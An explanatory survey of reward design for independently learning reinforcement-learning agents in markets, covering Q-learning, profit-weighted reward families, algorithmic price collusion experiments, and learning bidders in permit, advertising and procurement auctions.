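# Reward design for independent learning agents in markets and firm operations

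## Reward functions for agents that learn separately

Reinforcement learning trains computer programs by trial and error. The program, or agent, observes the state of its surroundings, picks an action, and one step later receives a reward, which Barto, in *Reinforcement Learning*, describes as simply a real number. The reward function is the rule that produces this number. Training adjusts the agent only to increase the long-run sum of its rewards, so if the designer leaves a goal out of the reward function, the agent will achieve it only by chance.

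Firms can use such agents to set prices, bid in auctions or order stock. When several firms, or several departments of one firm, do so, each agent needs its own reward function, usually the profit of the firm or unit it acts for. Profit is a measurable proxy for what the firm's owner wants, which probably includes staying solvent and avoiding lawsuits. Customers and competition authorities want other things. How well the proxy works depends on the quantity chosen and on what the other agents in the market are learning at the same time.

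Reward design rests on the reward hypothesis, the assumption that any goal can be expressed as maximising the expected sum of a stream of numbers. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2023) sets out exactly which conditions a goal must meet for this to hold, so a designer cannot assume that every goal qualifies. For example, "Make money, but never break the law" is not a running total, so whoever turns it into a reward has to decide how many euros to deduct for a violation.

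### How Q-learning uses the number

A large share of the market experiments use Q-learning, which Christopher Watkins introduced in 1989. The agent keeps a table with one entry, Q(s, a), for every state s and action a. The entry is an estimate of the long-run reward from taking action a in state s and choosing well from then on. After each step the agent corrects the one entry it has just used. In the form that Bertrand, Duque and colleagues (2023), in *Self-Play Q-Learners Can Provably Collude in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, give (with the notation slightly simplified), the correction is

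$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow Q(s,a) + \alpha\left[\,r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a') - Q(s,a)\right]$$

where r is the reward that has just arrived and s′ is the new state. The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much the next period's reward counts compared with this one's. The learning rate α sets how far the entry moves towards the fresh estimate.

In a simple example, two sellers, A and B, each choose a high or a low price every week. If both price high, each earns 8. If one undercuts the other, the undercutter earns 10 and the other earns 2. If both price low, each earns 4. The state is last week's pair of prices. Suppose both were high, and A's agent has an entry of 50 for "price low" in that state. It tries the low price while B stays high, and A earns 10. In the new state, A's best entry is 40, which is the value of earning 4 every week forever when the discount factor γ is 0.9, since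 4 / (1 − 0.9) = 40. The new estimate is therefore 10 + 0.9 × 40 = 46. This is 4 below the old entry, so with a learning rate α of 0.1, the entry drops from 50 to 49.6. The entry falls even though 10 is the largest profit in the game, because the estimate also includes the value of later profits.

The agent usually picks the action with the highest entry in its Q-table, but sometimes picks one at random because it learns nothing about actions it never tries. It doesn't need to know the demand curve. Q-learning lets an agent estimate a profit-maximising policy without knowing how one state leads to the next (*Learning to Charge More*, 2025).

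Q-learning needs a great deal of experience. The two-price game has four states and eight table entries. A standard experiment with fifteen prices per seller has 225 states and 3,375 entries, and *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing* (2026) estimates that visiting each entry twenty times on average would take 67,500 pricing periods, or about 185 years at one price a day. *Delegate Pricing Decisions to an Algorithm?* (2025) treats such slow live learning as impractical in real markets, but points to evidence that companies do use reinforcement learning in their pricing systems. *Algorithmic Pricing and Algorithmic Collusion* (2025) adds that there is little evidence that Q-learning in particular is widespread in those systems. The Q-learning experiments are therefore better read as models of what agents can learn from a reward than as replicas of software in use. For larger problems,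 researchers replace the table with a neural network that estimates the entries, called a deep Q-network.

### What makes a learner independent

An independent learner learns only from its own observations and rewards and treats the other agents as part of its surroundings. In *Learning Market Competition in Shared Spectrum* (2026), each wireless provider in a simulated market picks a price or a quantity, receives its own revenue (price times quantity) as the reward, and updates its own neural network from its own stored experience. Providers see the others' choices from the last few rounds, which make up the state, but they don't share rewards or value estimates.

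Rival firms have little choice about learning this way, as they do not pool their data. Inside a single firm the reason is more often size. A 2025 lecture at the University of Edinburgh gives the case of three robots with six actions each: one central controller has to choose among 6³ = 216 combinations, while three separate learners choose among six apiece. (Self-play, the arrangement that Bertrand and colleagues analyse, is a near relative. There both sides use the same table, so the agent in effect plays against a copy of itself.)

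### One family of rewards

Most of the rewards that researchers give to market agents fit a single formula. Write π for profit and let λ be a weight that the designer chooses:

$$r_i = \pi_i + \lambda \sum_{j \neq i} \pi_j$$

With λ = 0 the agent gets an own-profit reward. With λ = 1 it gets a joint reward, the total that all the agents earn. With λ = −1 it gets a relative reward, its own profit minus that of its rivals. Values between 0 and 1 give mixed rewards. Some designs add further terms to the formula, such as a penalty for holding too much stock.

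Here is what A's agent receives in the price game:

| A's price | B's price | Profits (A, B) | Own profit (λ = 0) | Joint (λ = 1) | Relative (λ = −1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | High | 8, 8 | 8 | 16 | 0 |
| Low | High | 10, 2 | 10 | 12 | 8 |
| High | Low | 2, 10 | 2 | 12 | −8 |
| Low | Low | 4, 4 | 4 | 8 | 0 |

Suppose A raises its price from low to high. If B's price is high, A's profit falls from 10 to 8 and B's rises from 2 to 8. If B's price is low, A's profit falls from 4 to 2 and B's rises from 4 to 10. Either way, A loses 2 and B gains 6, so A's reward changes by 6λ − 2. The high price therefore gives A a higher reward only when λ exceeds 1/3.

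This reward function does not include buyers' welfare. When λ is 1, the two agents cooperate as a cartel does, and a larger λ gives buyers' interests no more weight.

Apt and Schäfer (2011), in *Selfishness Level of Strategic Games*, ask what share of the group's total a designer must add to each player's own payoff to make the best outcome for the group stable, meaning that no player gains by departing from it alone. In the price game, undercutting gains the seller 2 and reduces the pair's total by 4, from 16 to 12, so the required share is 2/4, or 1/2. This agrees with the threshold above, because A's profit plus half the total is proportional to A's profit plus a third of B's. Apt and Schäfer also show how to convert between this formula and three others from the literature. The threshold for this game is 1/2, 1/3 or 1/4, depending on the formula, so a weight is hard to interpret without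 its formula.

Limiting firms to two prices makes the problem easier. Apt and Schäfer prove that no finite share is enough in the textbook models where firms choose quantities (Cournot competition) or prices (Bertrand competition) from a continuous range. In the Bertrand case, two sellers of identical goods charge the cartel price and split a profit of 16. If one of them cuts its price by a cent, it takes nearly all of the profit, while the total hardly changes. Its reward goes from 8 + 8λ to about 16, which is an improvement for every λ below 1.

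Tampuu, Matiisen and colleagues (2015), in *Multiagent Cooperation and Competition with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, tested almost the whole family of rewards, using a video game instead of a market. They trained two independent deep Q-networks to play Pong, in which two paddles bat a ball back and forth. A player who missed the ball always got −1. The experimenters varied only the other player's reward, in steps from +1 down to −1. If each player's "profit" is −1 per ball missed, these steps correspond to values of λ from −1 to 1.

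At λ = −1 the ball bounced off the paddles about 7 times per point, and at λ = 0.5 about 6 times. The count rose to roughly 410 at 0.75 and 655 at 1, with enormous variation between games, because the players only sometimes learned to pass the ball straight across indefinitely. Behaviour can therefore stay almost the same over a wide range of weights and then change abruptly. Tampuu and colleagues also saw an unintended effect: once the scorer's reward was zero or negative, the agents stopped serving the ball, and play restarted only when a random action launched it. Playing could only lose them reward, so not playing was a good strategy under the reward as written.

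### When the game repeats

The threshold of 1/3 comes from reasoning about a single period. It may not hold over repeated periods, because today's price may affect what the rival does next week.

Suppose both sellers follow the rule "price high if we both did the same thing last week, otherwise price low", which game theorists call Pavlov, or win-stay, lose-shift. A seller who undercuts earns 10 instead of 8 this week. Next week both price low and the seller earns 4 instead of 8, and the week after that both return to the high price. Undercutting therefore loses more than it gains when 4γ is greater than 2, that is, when the discount factor γ is above 0.5. Above that threshold, sellers rewarded only for their own profit (λ = 0) have no reason to undercut. Bertrand and colleagues prove that self-play Q-learners can learn this rule even when they start out always pricing low, provided that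 their initial Q-values are optimistic enough and that they learn slowly and explore little. Independent Q-learners in simulated markets also reach high prices when rewarded only for their own profit, though *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence* (2026) disputes that the threat of retaliation keeps those prices high.

So the discount factor is as much a part of the specification as λ, and a designer who leaves it at the software's default value unknowingly makes a choice about the market.

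### Why profit is the default, and what it leaves out

One reason to reward agents with profit is that firms already measure it and their owners want it. Economic models of competition also assume that firms maximise profit, so researchers can compare what these agents learn with a textbook prediction.

Habit may be another reason. In *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics*, Rawat (2026) writes that economists focus on specifying and estimating what people are trying to maximise, while engineers usually take the objective as given and ask how to compute the best policy. Pricing agents are built with engineering methods but operate in markets, which economists study, and their reward often gets only one line. In *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Dynamic Pricing* (2026), each seller's reward is its revenue minus its cost, and the stated global objective is the average of these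 rewards over all sellers. These are two different points in the family. The average is the joint reward divided by the number of sellers, and in the price game it falls from 8 to 4 when each agent pursues its own profit.

Profit is a proxy that leaves out several things a designer may care about. Average profit ignores risk, so a steady 8 every week and a coin toss between 0 and 16 are worth the same to the agent. It also ignores whatever happens after a training episode ends, and discounting shrinks much of what happens before. A euro from price-fixing adds as much as a euro from a better product, and harm to customers counts only if they buy less. A purchasing department can improve its own figures by ordering late and leaving the factory floor to deal with the shortage.

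*Dynamic Pricing in High-Speed Railways Using Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Villarrubia-Martin, Rodriguez-Benitez and colleagues, 2025) simulates three operators pricing tickets on a small rail network and measures how passengers fare. The operators compete on some routes and provide connecting trains for each other on others. Each agent could raise or lower its prices by up to 25% every simulated day. The reward was profit with costs set to zero, which amounts to ticket revenue. In the harder of two scenarios, about 220 passengers, 60% of them business travellers and 40% students, decided over seven days whether to travel. Passenger utility in the table is a score that combines price, travel time, transfers and similar factors.

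| Who sets the prices | Operators' total profit | Passenger utility | Passengers who travel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random price changes | 8,626 | 6.24 | 91.1% |
| Independent learners, own profit | 7,884 | 8.41 | 99.9% |
| Separate agents, joint reward | 10,268 | 5.27 | 89.3% |
| One agent running every service | 13,403 | 3.15 | 60.0% |

Passengers did best in the setting where operators did worst. The single agent, in effect a monopolist, set prices so high that no students took the train. The independent learners earned less than operators that changed prices at random, so rewarding every agent for its own profit does not guarantee profit. These results are averages over three training runs. The joint-reward agents also used a method that combines their value estimates, so the reward may not explain the whole gap between the two middle rows. Villarrubia-Martin and colleagues consider shared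 rewards impractical for real operators because of the legal limits on coordinating prices.

### What several learners add to the problem

*The End of Reward Engineering* (Su, Sun and Yu, 2026) describes reward design as manageable for one agent and intractable for many. "Intractable" seems too strong, because simple rewards often produce sensible behaviour, but the difficulties the paper lists are real.

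Credit assignment means working out how much of a shared result each agent caused. In the price game, both sellers receive the same joint reward of 12 whenever exactly one of them undercuts, regardless of which one did it. Two sellers can sort this out by watching prices, but when fifty departments share one company-wide profit figure, each department's contribution is small and hard to separate from the effects of the other forty-nine. One solution is to use difference rewards, which give each agent the group's result minus what it would have been without that agent's action. This requires estimating a result that was never observed.

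*The challenge of hidden gifts in multi-agent reinforcement learning* (Malenfant and Richards, 2025) shows how bad this can get even on a tiny task. Two agents move around a grid. Each has a locked door and earns a small reward for opening it, and if both doors open, both agents also receive a larger collective reward. There is only one key, so the first agent to use it has to drop it for the other. The other agent sees only the squares around it and cannot tell whether someone left the key there or it had been there all along. The researchers tested a range of well-known methods, several of them built for credit assignment, and every one earned the collective reward less often than agents acting at random. Showing the agents whether their door was open and whether they held the key did not fix the problem. Adding a record of each agent's own last action helped only the simplest learner,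 a plain policy-gradient agent that adjusts its action probabilities directly. A department that promptly returns a shared forklift is in a similar position, because the benefit appears later and in another department's accounts.

An independent learner's environment also changes during training, because it treats its rivals as part of the environment and they are learning too. The same action in the same state can therefore earn a different reward later on. *A Modular Perspective for Modeling MARL Systems* (2026) uses the usual name for this, the moving target problem, and notes that it gets worse the less the agents know about each other's policies. In the price game, if B begins by choosing at random, A's low price earns 7 on average and its high price 5, so A rightly learns to price low. If B later settles on the Pavlov rule, what A learned is out of date. *Convergence to collusion in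 algorithmic pricing* makes the related point that agents cannot learn to collude while their rivals are pricing at random, because such rivals will not punish anyone. Agents can therefore learn different things from the same reward at different stages of training, and a test against a fixed opponent covers only one of those stages.

In the railway study, each agent's reward is the rise in its total profit since the day before. Villarrubia-Martin and colleagues warn that a daily reward like this may encourage predatory pricing, in which an operator cuts fares sharply to take customers from a competitor and the market as a whole suffers later. The concern is reasonable, but the short episode may matter more than the daily reward. Each episode lasts seven days, and with the discount factor of 0.99 that most of the tested methods use, income on the last day still counts for about 94% of income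 on the first. The daily rewards therefore add up to nearly the week's profit. They leave out everything after the seventh day, when a competitor might have left the route or travellers might have gone back to their cars. In one training run, the only price changes the operators made were the largest cuts available, and total profit averaged 2,503. In another run with the same reward and method but a different random seed, some operators raised prices while another cut them, and total profit averaged 7,856. The first run looks more like agents stuck in mutual undercutting than like predation, since none of them had a later period in which to recover the loss.

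Shorter intervals create a separate problem because a discount factor applies per period. An agent that reprices every hour with γ at 0.95 values profit a day ahead at less than a third of profit now, a steeper discount than any owner would want. *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing* avoids this by training agents on average reward per period, which removes the need to choose a discount factor for very short periods.

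Finally, how well a reward serves its owner depends on the rewards the other owners chose. Suppose A's agent has λ = 1/2, B's agent has λ = 0, and both reason one period at a time. A's agent then prices high whatever B's does, and B's agent prices low, so A's owner earns 2 and B's earns 10. If A's owner had used plain profit instead, each owner would have earned 4. If both agents had λ = 1/2, each owner would have earned 8. An owner therefore can't tell whether a weight of 1/2 is a good idea without knowing the reward of the rival's agent, which the rival will not disclose in most markets.

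Su and colleagues propose that designers describe the goal in ordinary language and let a language model turn it into a reward. Their best evidence comes from single robots. On 29 simulated tasks, rewards written by GPT-4 beat those written by human experts 83% of the time. They concede that there are still few demonstrations with several agents, and that an instruction such as "agents should cooperate" can be read in many ways. Two rival sellers, for example, could follow it by both keeping their prices high.

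## Two refineries bidding for pollution permits under three rewards

*The Problem of Social Cost in Multi-Agent General Reinforcement Learning* (Ng, Yang-Zhao and Cadogan-Cowper, 2025) compares own-profit, joint and relative rewards in a small simulated market for pollution permits. Two oil refineries each use their own Q-learning agent to bid for permits. The three runs of the market have the same settings and random seed, and differ only in the reward.

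Each refinery makes a profit of $0.20 on every litre of fuel and can produce up to 100 million litres a day. One refinery emits twice as much greenhouse gas per litre as the other. Without a limit, both would run at full capacity and emit about 303,000 tons a day. The regulator limits emissions to 15,000 tons a day by selling that many one-ton permits in five daily auctions of 3,000 each. These are second-price auctions, so the higher bidder wins and pays the loser's bid.

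The value of a batch of permits depends on how many a refinery already holds. The first 3,000 let the cleaner refinery produce 42 million litres, but 3,000 more add only 8 million, because emissions rise steeply at higher output.

| Batch of 3,000 permits | Worth to the cleaner refinery | Worth to the dirtier refinery |
|---|---|---|
| First | $8.4m | $6.1m |
| Second | $1.6m | $2.4m |
| Third | $1.0m | $0.9m |

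In each auction an agent chooses among 170 possible bids, spaced $50,000 apart. Its state is the number of permits that each refinery has won so far. The agent doesn't see earlier bids.

Let π be the profit from one auction, meaning the value of the batch to the winner minus the price it pays. The loser earns nothing. The three rewards for agent i are then

$$r_i^{\text{own}} = \begin{cases} \pi & \text{if } i \text{ wins} \\ 0 & \text{if } i \text{ loses} \end{cases} \qquad r_i^{\text{joint}} = \pi \qquad r_i^{\text{relative}} = \begin{cases} \pi & \text{if } i \text{ wins} \\ -\pi & \text{if } i \text{ loses} \end{cases}$$

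which correspond to λ = 0, 1 and −1 in the general formula. For comparison, Ng and colleagues also worked through the auctions with bidders that don't learn and always bid the full value of the next batch.

| Bidders | Daily profit (cleaner, dirtier) | Paid for permits | Average price per permit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-learning, bid full value | $3.1m, $5.3m | $11.2m | $747 |
| Q-learners, own profit | about $9m each | about $1.5m | about $100 |
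| Q-learners, joint reward | $11.04m, $8.45m | nothing | $0 |
| Q-learners, relative reward | depends on who wins ties | about $8.3m | oscillates around $550 |

Agents rewarded only for their own profit together made about $18m, or 92% of the $19.49m made under the joint reward. A regulator who banned joint rewards for building collusion into the software would have recovered very little of the lost revenue.

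The refineries made no more fuel when the permit price collapsed. With both the non-learning bidders and the joint-reward agents, the cleaner refinery ended up with 9,000 permits and the dirtier one with 6,000. Output was about 97 million litres in both cases, and emissions stayed at the cap. The only difference was that the refineries kept the $11.2m. The own-profit agents probably found the same split, since their $18m in profit plus $1.5m for permits adds up to $19.5m, about the most that 15,000 permits can be worth to these two refineries.

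The price does matter if the regulator uses it to judge what tightening the cap would cost. Ng and colleagues present the auction as a way to find what pollution should cost through the market, so that no official has to estimate it. Removing one of the five batches of permits would cost the refineries about $1.0m, or $333 a permit. A regulator who relied on a price of $100 would underestimate that cost by more than two thirds.

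### Why holding back pays

In a single second-price auction, a bidder can't do better than bid what the item is worth to it, because its own bid decides whether it wins but the rival's bid sets the price. This reasoning doesn't hold over five auctions in a row, because a refinery that wins one batch will bid less for the next.

Suppose the cleaner refinery sits out the first auction, but both refineries otherwise bid full value. The dirtier refinery gets the first batch for nothing. A second batch is worth only $2.4m to it, so the cleaner refinery pays $2.4m for its first batch instead of $6.1m. If both bid full value in the remaining three auctions, the cleaner refinery ends the day with a profit of $6.8m instead of $3.1m, and the dirtier one with $6.9m instead of $5.3m. A Q-learner can learn to sit out the first auction by trial and error because its estimates include later profits.

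With the joint reward, any payment for permits is a loss to both agents, so one would expect a price of zero. Both agents bid zero in the first auction and leave the result to a random tie-break. Whichever refinery wins then lets the other have the second batch. The third goes to the dirtier refinery and the last two to the cleaner one. Ng and colleagues stress that the agents learned this only by observing permit holdings, with no explicit communication. But each agent's reward contained the other refinery's profit, which real competitors would have to disclose to each other. The own-profit reward doesn't require this disclosure, so its 92% is the more worrying result in practice. The dirtier refinery's owner would also have little reason to agree to a joint reward, since the refinery made $8.45m under it, roughly half a million less than when each agent pursued its own profit.

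The relative reward kept the price up, but it could also waste permits. On one sampled day the cleaner refinery won all five batches and made $1.6m, while the dirtier one won none. Total output was 62 million litres instead of 97 million, for the same emissions. The cleaner refinery paid $1.9m for its third batch, which was worth only $1.0m to it but $6.1m to its rival. It did so because winning the batch reduced its reward by 0.9 million, while losing it to the rival would have reduced its reward by more than 4 million.

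The last auction of the day is the easiest to analyse, since nothing comes after it. Write ρ₁ and ρ₂ for what the batch is worth to each refinery, and suppose both bid b. Refinery 1 gets a reward of ρ₁ − b if it wins and −(ρ₂ − b) if it loses. These are equal when

$$b = \frac{\rho_1 + \rho_2}{2}$$

Each refinery would rather win if both bids are below this amount and lose if both are above it. On the sampled day the final batch was worth $0.6m to the cleaner refinery and $6.1m to the dirtier one, so the formula gives $3.35m. The agents had learned to bid $3.4m, one step higher. Because their bids were equal, the permits went to one of them at random, regardless of which refinery valued them more.

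Ng and colleagues used a single seed, so their results can't show how often own-profit agents end up near $100 a permit. In the railway simulation, changing only the seed completely changed the outcome. The ordering of the three rewards would probably survive more runs, because the joint reward strongly pushes the price towards zero and the relative reward strongly pushes it away. The own-profit price is the least certain of the three, and it also matters most because most firms would choose that reward.

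Holding back is also easiest with two bidders, because the price falls as soon as one of them bids low. With ten refineries, nine would have to bid low in the same auction for the price to fall.

### Changing the auction instead of the reward

Banchio and Skrzypacz (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence and Auction Design*, kept the reward fixed at own profit and changed the payment rule. Two Q-learners bid repeatedly for an item worth 1 to each of them, with 19 possible bids from 0.05 to 0.95. The winner paid the other's bid in the second-price version and its own bid in the first-price version. If bidders think only about the current auction, theory predicts that both will bid 0.95 under either rule. Over 1,000 simulations of a million auctions each, the second-price auction eventually brought in 0.95 per item and the first-price auction 0.24. That fourfold difference is nearly as large as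 the gap between the relative and own-profit rewards in the permit market.

Banchio and Skrzypacz tested several explanations. One was that second-price auctions are easier to learn because bidding high is the best policy whatever the rival does. But the agents still bid competitively when the winner paid a weighted average of the two bids, mostly the loser's, even though no single bid was then best in every case. It also made little difference whether agents experimented with all bids or only with neighbouring ones. The best-supported explanation concerns what happens after one agent outbids the other.

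Suppose both agents in a first-price auction bid 0.30 and each wins half the time, for an average profit of 0.35. One tries 0.35, wins every time and earns 0.65. The other starts losing, experiments and eventually settles on 0.35 too, so each now earns 0.325 on average. The agents' tables still hold a higher estimate for 0.30 from when both were bidding it, so their bids drift back down. In a second-price auction, the agent that outbids its rival has no reason to stop at 0.35, because a bid of 0.95 wins at the same price. The next time the two agents bid the same amount, that amount tends to be higher.

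Telling losers what bid would have won removes the tendency towards low bids. An agent that knows its rival's bid can work out what every possible bid would have earned and update every entry in its table at once. While the rival bids 0.35, the entry for 0.30 falls, since 0.30 would have won nothing. With this change, first-price bids rose almost to the competitive level, although the reward was unchanged. Google began telling bidders the minimum winning bid when it moved its display-advertising auctions to the first-price format in 2019.

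The remedy depends on bidders receiving truthful information. *Do Not Trust The Auctioneer* (2026) analyses auctions in which a losing bidder sees the higher of the real competing bid and a fake one. The fake bid doesn't change who wins, but it distorts what the loser learns for next time. Banchio and Skrzypacz also warn that agents that remember past bids could use the extra information to coordinate.

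The permit market also used second-price auctions, yet own-profit agents there got the price down to about $100, so the format alone does not protect a seller. The most likely reason for the difference is what the agents can observe. In the Banchio and Skrzypacz simulations, the agents have no state and can't tell who won last time. The refineries' agents see who holds what, so they can take turns, and they have a reason to because each extra batch is worth less to them. In theory, taking turns is easier to sustain in second-price auctions. The bidder whose turn it is can bid close to full value without paying more, and a rival who outbids it has to pay the amount of that bid.

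The low first-price bids also depend on how the agents are set up. Bichler, Gupta and Oberlechner (2023), in *Revenue in First- and Second-Price Display Advertising Auctions*, reproduced them and then altered the agents. The original agents began with every table entry at 100, more than any bid could earn in the long run, so that they would try every bid. When Bichler and colleagues set the entries to zero and kept the rate of random exploration constant, bids settled at the competitive level. Lowering the discount factor from 0.99 to 0.25 also raised bids, as did pairing a Q-learner with Exp3, an algorithm that gradually shifts probability towards bids that have done well. Two firms that buy different software, or set it up differently, may therefore not end up with low bids.

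*Designing Auctions when Algorithms Learn to Bid* (Rawat, 2023) varied ten features of the market and the agents together, across 1,024 simulations with Q-learners. Average revenue was 0.819 in first-price auctions and 0.813 in second-price ones, a difference well within chance. Going from two bidders to four raised revenue by 21%. Updating the whole Q-table at once, which had restored competition in the earlier study, lowered revenue by about 0.07 on average. Half of the simulations used a discount factor of zero, so their agents ignored later auctions. Averages can also hide a large effect under particular settings. Still, a seller who doesn't know how the bidders' agents work would do better to recruit more bidders than to focus on the payment rule.

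### When the lowest bid wins

Governments often buy through auctions that the lowest bidder wins. In *AI Collusion in Procurement Auctions*, Tai (2026) simulated two firms with zero costs that could bid from 0 to 1 in steps of 1/6. Each firm was a Q-learner whose reward was its own profit, which equaled its bid if it bid lower than its rival, half its bid in a tie, and zero otherwise. The state was the previous pair of bids. If its rival bids 1/6, a firm that considers only the current contract can do no better than to bid 1/6 too.

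After 100,000 contracts, bids averaged about 0.6 over 100 runs, more than three times the competitive level. Even the 5th-percentile bid was 0.5. In one run, the agents' learned responses looked like punishment. If one firm bid 2/3 and the other undercut it with 1/2, the first would drop to 1/6 on the next contract. Tai treats this as suggestive only. Adding a third firm lowered the average bid to 1/3. As in the pricing experiments, real firms would struggle to get this much practice, and they might lose a lot of money while learning.

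Sadoune, Joanis and Lodi (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion and the Minimum Price Markov Game*, found much less collusion in a simpler version, where each firm bids either a fair price or an inflated one. With two equal firms, deep Q-networks both chose the inflated price in 16% of rounds, and three other kinds of learner did so in 3% to 10%. The exception was UCB (upper confidence bound), at 58%. UCB picks the action whose value could plausibly be highest given the evidence so far. It uses no randomness, so two identical copies make the same choice almost every time. Neither learns much about what it would gain by undercutting the other, and the inflated price looks better than the fair one because both firms nearly always charge it together. When two equal firms always make the same choice, each earns exactly half of the joint profit, so they learn the same thing from an own-profit reward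 as from a joint one.

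## Two sellers each rewarded with their own profit

Agents each rewarded with their own profit can keep prices low when they bid in an auction and high when they sell. Most later work either copies or disputes an experiment in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues, 2020), in which two Q-learners sold competing products to the same buyers until both stopped changing their behaviour. Each agent had its own Q-table and was rewarded with its own profit. The agents could see each other's last prices but could not communicate, and they started with no knowledge of demand.

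In each period, every buyer picks one of the two products or buys nothing. The share of buyers who choose seller i is

$$q_i = \frac{e^{(2-p_i)/0.25}}{e^{(2-p_1)/0.25} + e^{(2-p_2)/0.25} + 1}$$

where p₁ and p₂ are the two prices. The 2 is the quality of each product, and the 1 in the denominator stands for buying nothing. The 0.25 sets how much buyers care which product they get. With a smaller number, more of them would switch to save a little money. Each unit costs the seller 1, so the reward is

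$$r_i = (p_i - 1)\,q_i$$

If each seller makes its best one-period reply to the other, both charge the competitive price of 1.47. A single owner of both products would charge the monopoly price of 1.93. Calvano and colleagues let the agents choose among fifteen evenly spaced prices from 1.43 to 1.97. The state was the pair of prices from the previous period, and the discount factor was 0.95.

At first the agents priced at random. The chance of a random price then fell slowly, to 67% after 100,000 periods and 2% after a million in the main version. A session ended once neither agent's preferred price had changed in any of the 225 states for 100,000 consecutive periods. Calvano and colleagues ran 1,000 sessions for each setting and tried 10,000 combinations of learning rate and exploration speed.

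### The profit-gain index

To compare results across markets, they measured how far profit had moved from the competitive level towards the monopoly level:

$$\Delta = \frac{\bar{\pi} - \pi^N}{\pi^M - \pi^N}$$

Here π̄ is the average profit per seller after the agents settle, π^N is the competitive profit and π^M is the monopoly profit. The index is 0 under competition and 1 under monopoly. It was between 70% and 90% for every combination of learning rate and exploration speed, and 85% in the main version.

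| | Price | Profit per seller | Buyers who buy nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competition | 1.47 | 0.223 | 6% |
| Learned (Δ = 85%) | about 1.77 | 0.320 | about 17% |
| Monopoly | 1.93 | 0.338 | 27% |

The learned price and the share of buyers in the middle row are based on the assumption that both sellers charge the same price, which they did in only about a quarter of the sessions. In the others, they settled on two different prices or moved through a short cycle of prices.

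The index makes the price rise look larger than it is. A price of 1.77 is about two thirds of the way from the competitive price to the monopoly price, but it brings in most of the extra profit because profit hardly changes near the monopoly price. Studies that apply the same formula to prices report about 0.67 for similar behaviour.

Calvano and colleagues then changed the market and left the reward alone.

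| Market | Average profit gain |
|---|---|
| Two sellers, main version | 85% |
| Three sellers | 64% |
| Four sellers | 56% |
| One seller's unit cost cut from 1 to 0.25 | 71% |
| Demand varies at random | 80% (small swings), 70% (larger swings) |
| One seller enters and leaves at random | just under 60% |
| 100 possible prices instead of 15 | 70% |

Part of the drop with more sellers comes from too little exploration. A third seller increases each agent's table from 3,375 entries to about 50,000. When the agents explored for longer to make up for this, three sellers reached about 75%.

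*Artificial Collusion* (den Boer, Meylahn and Schinkel, 2022) raises two objections to the index. The first is that it doesn't measure collusion. Two sellers who charged the monopoly price whatever happened would score 100%, even though either could undercut the other without retaliation.

Second, the index doesn't measure what the owners gain. With a discount factor of 0.95, everything after the first 165 periods adds less than 0.1% to the total that the agents maximise, and the agents need hundreds of thousands of periods to settle. In those first 165 periods they price almost entirely at random. Random pricing earns about 0.28 per period in this market, more than the competitive 0.22, but only because nearly all of the fifteen allowed prices are above the competitive one. When den Boer and colleagues centred the list on the competitive price, random pricing earned 0.17. Early profit therefore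 depends heavily on the list of allowed prices, and whoever writes the list needs to know roughly where the competitive price is.

The arithmetic in this second objection is correct, but the objection depends on the owner having the same discount factor as the agent. That discounting is far too steep for an owner whose agent reprices every hour. Customers also pay the settled price for as long as the agents stay in use. A designer can't simply raise the agent's discount factor to fix the mismatch, because Den Boer and colleagues found that the profit gain falls again as the factor gets very close to 1, with a large fall on the centred price list.

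### What follows a forced price cut

Calvano and colleagues first tested whether prices were high because the agents had failed to learn that undercutting is profitable, by removing any reason not to undercut. When they lowered the discount factor to 0.35, the profit gain fell to 16%, most of which could come from the spacing between the prices agents could choose. Agents with no memory of past prices, which cannot respond to an undercut, also priced close to the competitive level.

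After the agents had settled, the experimenters forced one of them to undercut the other for a single period, using the price that would earn it the most in that period. The other agent kept following its learned rule, and the first returned to its own learned rule in the next period.

When both sellers settled on the same price, it was most often 1.78. Cutting from there to about 1.60 raised a seller's profit for that period by roughly a tenth. In the next period, the rival cut its price by 13%, to about 1.54. The seller that had undercut was no longer forced to charge a low price, but it still kept its price low, slightly above its rival's. Prices then climbed back, usually within five to seven periods. Overall, the undercutting seller lost 3% to 4% of its discounted profit on average, and the cut was unprofitable in more than 95% of cases.

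When the forced cut was small, both agents lowered their prices further in the next period. Calvano and colleagues argue that this is a sign of punishment, because prices that were merely drifting back to their resting point would not fall further. They also calculated each agent's best reply to the other's learned rule. In about half of the sessions, both agents were playing their best reply at the prices they reached, and the average shortfall across all sessions was 0.2%. They conclude that the agents had learned tacit collusion as economists define it, with high prices sustained by a threat of retaliation.

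### Whether the agents learned to punish

Den Boer and colleagues built a counterexample with only two prices, and it also works in the price game with profits of 8, 10, 2 and 4. Both sellers price low after a week in which A was low and B was high, and price high after any other week. If an experimenter forces A to undercut, both sellers price low the following week and high again the week after. As with Pavlov, the rule of pricing high only after both sellers did the same thing, A's cut doesn't pay if the discount factor is above 0.5. The price chart would look just like the one Calvano and colleagues read as punishment.

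But if B undercut every week, A would keep charging the high price, and B would earn 10 a week instead of 8. B's rule is therefore not a best reply to A's, and B charges the high price only because its training never led it to the better option.

Forcing B to undercut as well would expose this particular pair, so the example shows that the chart is weak evidence, not that the conclusion is wrong. Den Boer and colleagues also simulated the two-price market 1,000 times to see how common such cases are. In 41% of the runs, both agents learned Pavlov. In another 2%, both learned grim trigger, which prices high until anyone undercuts and low forever after. In about 4%, both ended up always pricing low, and in the remaining 53%, the two rules were not best replies to each other. Yet both sellers charged the high price about 75% of the time, so many of the high prices did not come from a pair of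 retaliating rules in equilibrium.

The full market has fifteen prices instead of two, which allows far too many possible rules to list. *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence*, an audit from November 2026, trained 1,024 pairs of agents in this market for two million periods each, then switched learning off and tested the rules they had learned. The original findings held up. Prices settled about two thirds of the way to the monopoly price. When one seller was forced to cut its price, the rival lowered its own in 1,013 pairs, and in 98% of pairs both sellers returned to their previous behavior.

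The auditors then forced one seller to raise its price to the monopoly level, which benefits the rival. The rival cut its price anyway in 960 pairs, on average from 1.78 to 1.51. It would be strange for a cartel to start a price war because a member had charged too much, though the auditors concede that a punishing rule may in theory respond to any departure from the usual price, including increases.

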